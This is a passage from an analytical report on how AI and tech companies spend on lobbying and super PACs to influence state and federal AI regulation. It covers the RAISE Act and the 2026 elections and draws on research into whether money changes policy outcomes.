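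Alphabet, Google's parent, and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying spending on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). New York's lobbying reports give no amount for each bill, so outsiders can't be much more precise than that. The reports also don't show whether either company wanted Governor Hochul to sign the act.

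State spending is also small compared with what the same companies spend in Washington. Meta spent nearly $6 million on federal lobbying between April and June 2026, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), which is more than it reported spending in California in all of 2025. Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying in the same three months, nearly ten times what it spent on lobbying in California in 2025.

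### Super PACs in the races for Congress

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, the committee that attacked Alex Bores over the RAISE Act, wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

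Leading the Future spent at least $500,000 on each of three Republican House candidates in Texas and North Carolina, and all three won their March primaries, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026).

Leading the Future's biggest fight was the June primary for a House seat in New York City. It spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, while Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another Democrat who campaigned on AI safety, so the result could either discourage or reassure a state legislator considering an AI bill. The prospect of an $8 million opposition campaign still puts pressure on such a legislator, since few state lawmakers expect to face one.

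La Shawn Ford, an Illinois state representative who had supported bills regulating AI and cryptocurrency, won a congressional primary in March even though crypto super PACs spent $2.5 million to stop him (Fortune, 2026).

Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election, spending about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican who lost her Senate race in South Carolina. Most Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races also lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

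Super PACs can improve their apparent record by backing candidates who would win anyway. Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC network, advertised a win rate of about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by November 4. Crypto supplied about two-thirds of the super PACs' money, so the count is only a rough guide to how AI money performed.

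Federal records also have gaps. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules, because a payment to a new company can hide who ultimately received the money and what it was for.

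### Money in the state races

Technology donors did much better in California's legislative races. California Leads, funded mostly by Meta and Google, spent $17 million. Grow California, funded mainly by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen and the investor Tim Draper, spent $24 million. *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that almost all the candidates the two groups favored won, and that at least nine business-backed Democrats are going to Sacramento.

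Mark Pulido, a city councilmember, ran for the Assembly in parts of Los Angeles and Orange counties. In April, Ada Briceño, a labor leader endorsed by the state Democratic Party, led him in her own polls. Outside groups then spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting him before the June 2 primary, most of it from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Two cardrooms spent $500,000 on her side. She blames the money for her defeat. Her own polls are weak evidence for that, but the eighteen-to-one gap in outside spending is still concerning.

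Research on campaigns may explain why these results differ from the federal ones. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 49 field experiments and found that contacting voters changed almost nobody's choice in general elections. They found larger effects in primaries, where voters can't fall back on party labels. California's groups mostly backed one Democrat against another in races that voters knew little about. In South Carolina, the party label was on the ballot in a year when voters were turning against Republicans.

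Meta used the same approach elsewhere with smaller sums. A committee it funded spent more than $1.2 million on Republicans in the Texas primaries, including about $495,000 on a candidate for comptroller, according to Texas Scorecard. In Illinois, Meta gave $750,000 to a committee supporting four Democrats for the state House. Rallies' *Meta Pours $750K into Illinois Primaries Ahead of Social Media Tax Vote* links the money to social media taxes, data center incentives and limits on algorithms for minors. The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110–0 two months after the primary.

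California's new legislators will vote on the bills that follow from the state agency's call for mandatory testing and shutdown powers, and some of them won their seats partly thanks to money from Meta and Google. How they will vote is not yet known. The donors had other interests, including crypto and a proposed wealth tax, so they may have backed the candidates more for their general friendliness to business than for their views on AI.

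Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, a nonprofit that favors AI regulation, told CalMatters that legislators worry about a company's war chest even if the company never spends it against them. That is plausible, but this worry would not appear in lobbying reports or campaign filings.

### What research finds about money and outcomes

The standard study of lobbying and outcomes is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Baumgartner, Berry, Hojnacki and colleagues. They asked Washington lobbyists about the issue each had worked on most recently, which gave them a sample of 98 issues that included obscure disputes as well as famous ones. They followed those issues for four years from 1999.

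On about 60% of the 98 issues, policy had not changed at all after four years. The side with more money won only slightly more often than the side with less, and none of the study's measures of resources predicted outcomes well. Defending existing policy was a much bigger advantage than having more money.

The authors do not conclude that money is harmless, because they argue that existing policy already reflects the earlier victories of wealthy groups, so a rich group that only keeps things as they are has won something. Budgets are also hard to compare because opposing sides are often mixed. A large company may side with a small charity against opponents that include other large companies, as happened in Illinois.

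Groups spend most when they expect a hard fight, so spending may affect outcomes even if it correlates only weakly with winning. Lobbying records can't show whether it does, because they rarely list how much anyone spent on a given issue.

Lobbying against a new law seems to be more effective than lobbying for it. *Negative Lobbying and Policy Outcomes* (McKay, 2012) used interviews with Washington lobbyists to estimate that it took about 3.5 lobbyists in favor of a proposal to offset one against it. The interviews date from the 1980s, and the exact ratio may not apply to state legislatures today. But an advantage for opponents fits state legislatures, where a bill can stall at many points.

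On most AI transparency bills, the technology industry is defending existing policy. Its money has helped less when it needed a legislature to act, as when it tried to delay Colorado's law in the spring of 2025 and to pass the federal moratorium that summer.

Campaign donations help people get access to senior officials. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local members. When the group revealed that the people attending were campaign donors, senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend. The experiment measured attendance at meetings, not votes. But lobbyists use meetings to argue for changes such as narrower definitions, and AI bills have lost much of their content through small changes of that kind.

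The only figures on results in California's own records come from CalMatters, which compared organizations' public positions with what happened to the bills in 2023 and 2024. Corporate lobbying succeeded about 60% of the time, and two large unions got their way on nearly 70% of their bills. CalMatters counts opponents as successful whenever a bill fails in the legislature, whatever the reason, but as unsuccessful if the legislature passes the bill and the governor vetoes it. It therefore counts the companies that fought SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, as having lost.

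### Copied bills and business influence in the states

Businesses can also influence state legislatures by supplying the text of a bill. In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, Hertel-Fernandez (2014) studied laws based on texts from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group that brings together companies and conservative legislators. Legislators relied more on ALEC's texts if they were conservative or had less time and help to write their own.

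This supports part of the account of the Virginia privacy law, which lobbyists brought to other state legislatures. A company that supplies a ready-made bill also writes its definitions.

Copying model legislation does not guarantee passage. In 2019 an investigation by USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity found at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model legislation over eight years. More than 2,100 of them, about a fifth, became law, which is close to the rate for state bills in general. Model bills may cover more disputed subjects than the average bill, in which case a fifth would be a good result, but the figures don't suggest that a prepared text is enough to pass a bill.

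Supporters of regulation also copy bill language from other states, so a concession won from one legislator spreads without further lobbying. The narrow definition of a safety incident in California's SB 53 is now law in New York and Illinois, where no lobbying report would connect it to the opponents Wiener was trying to satisfy in California.
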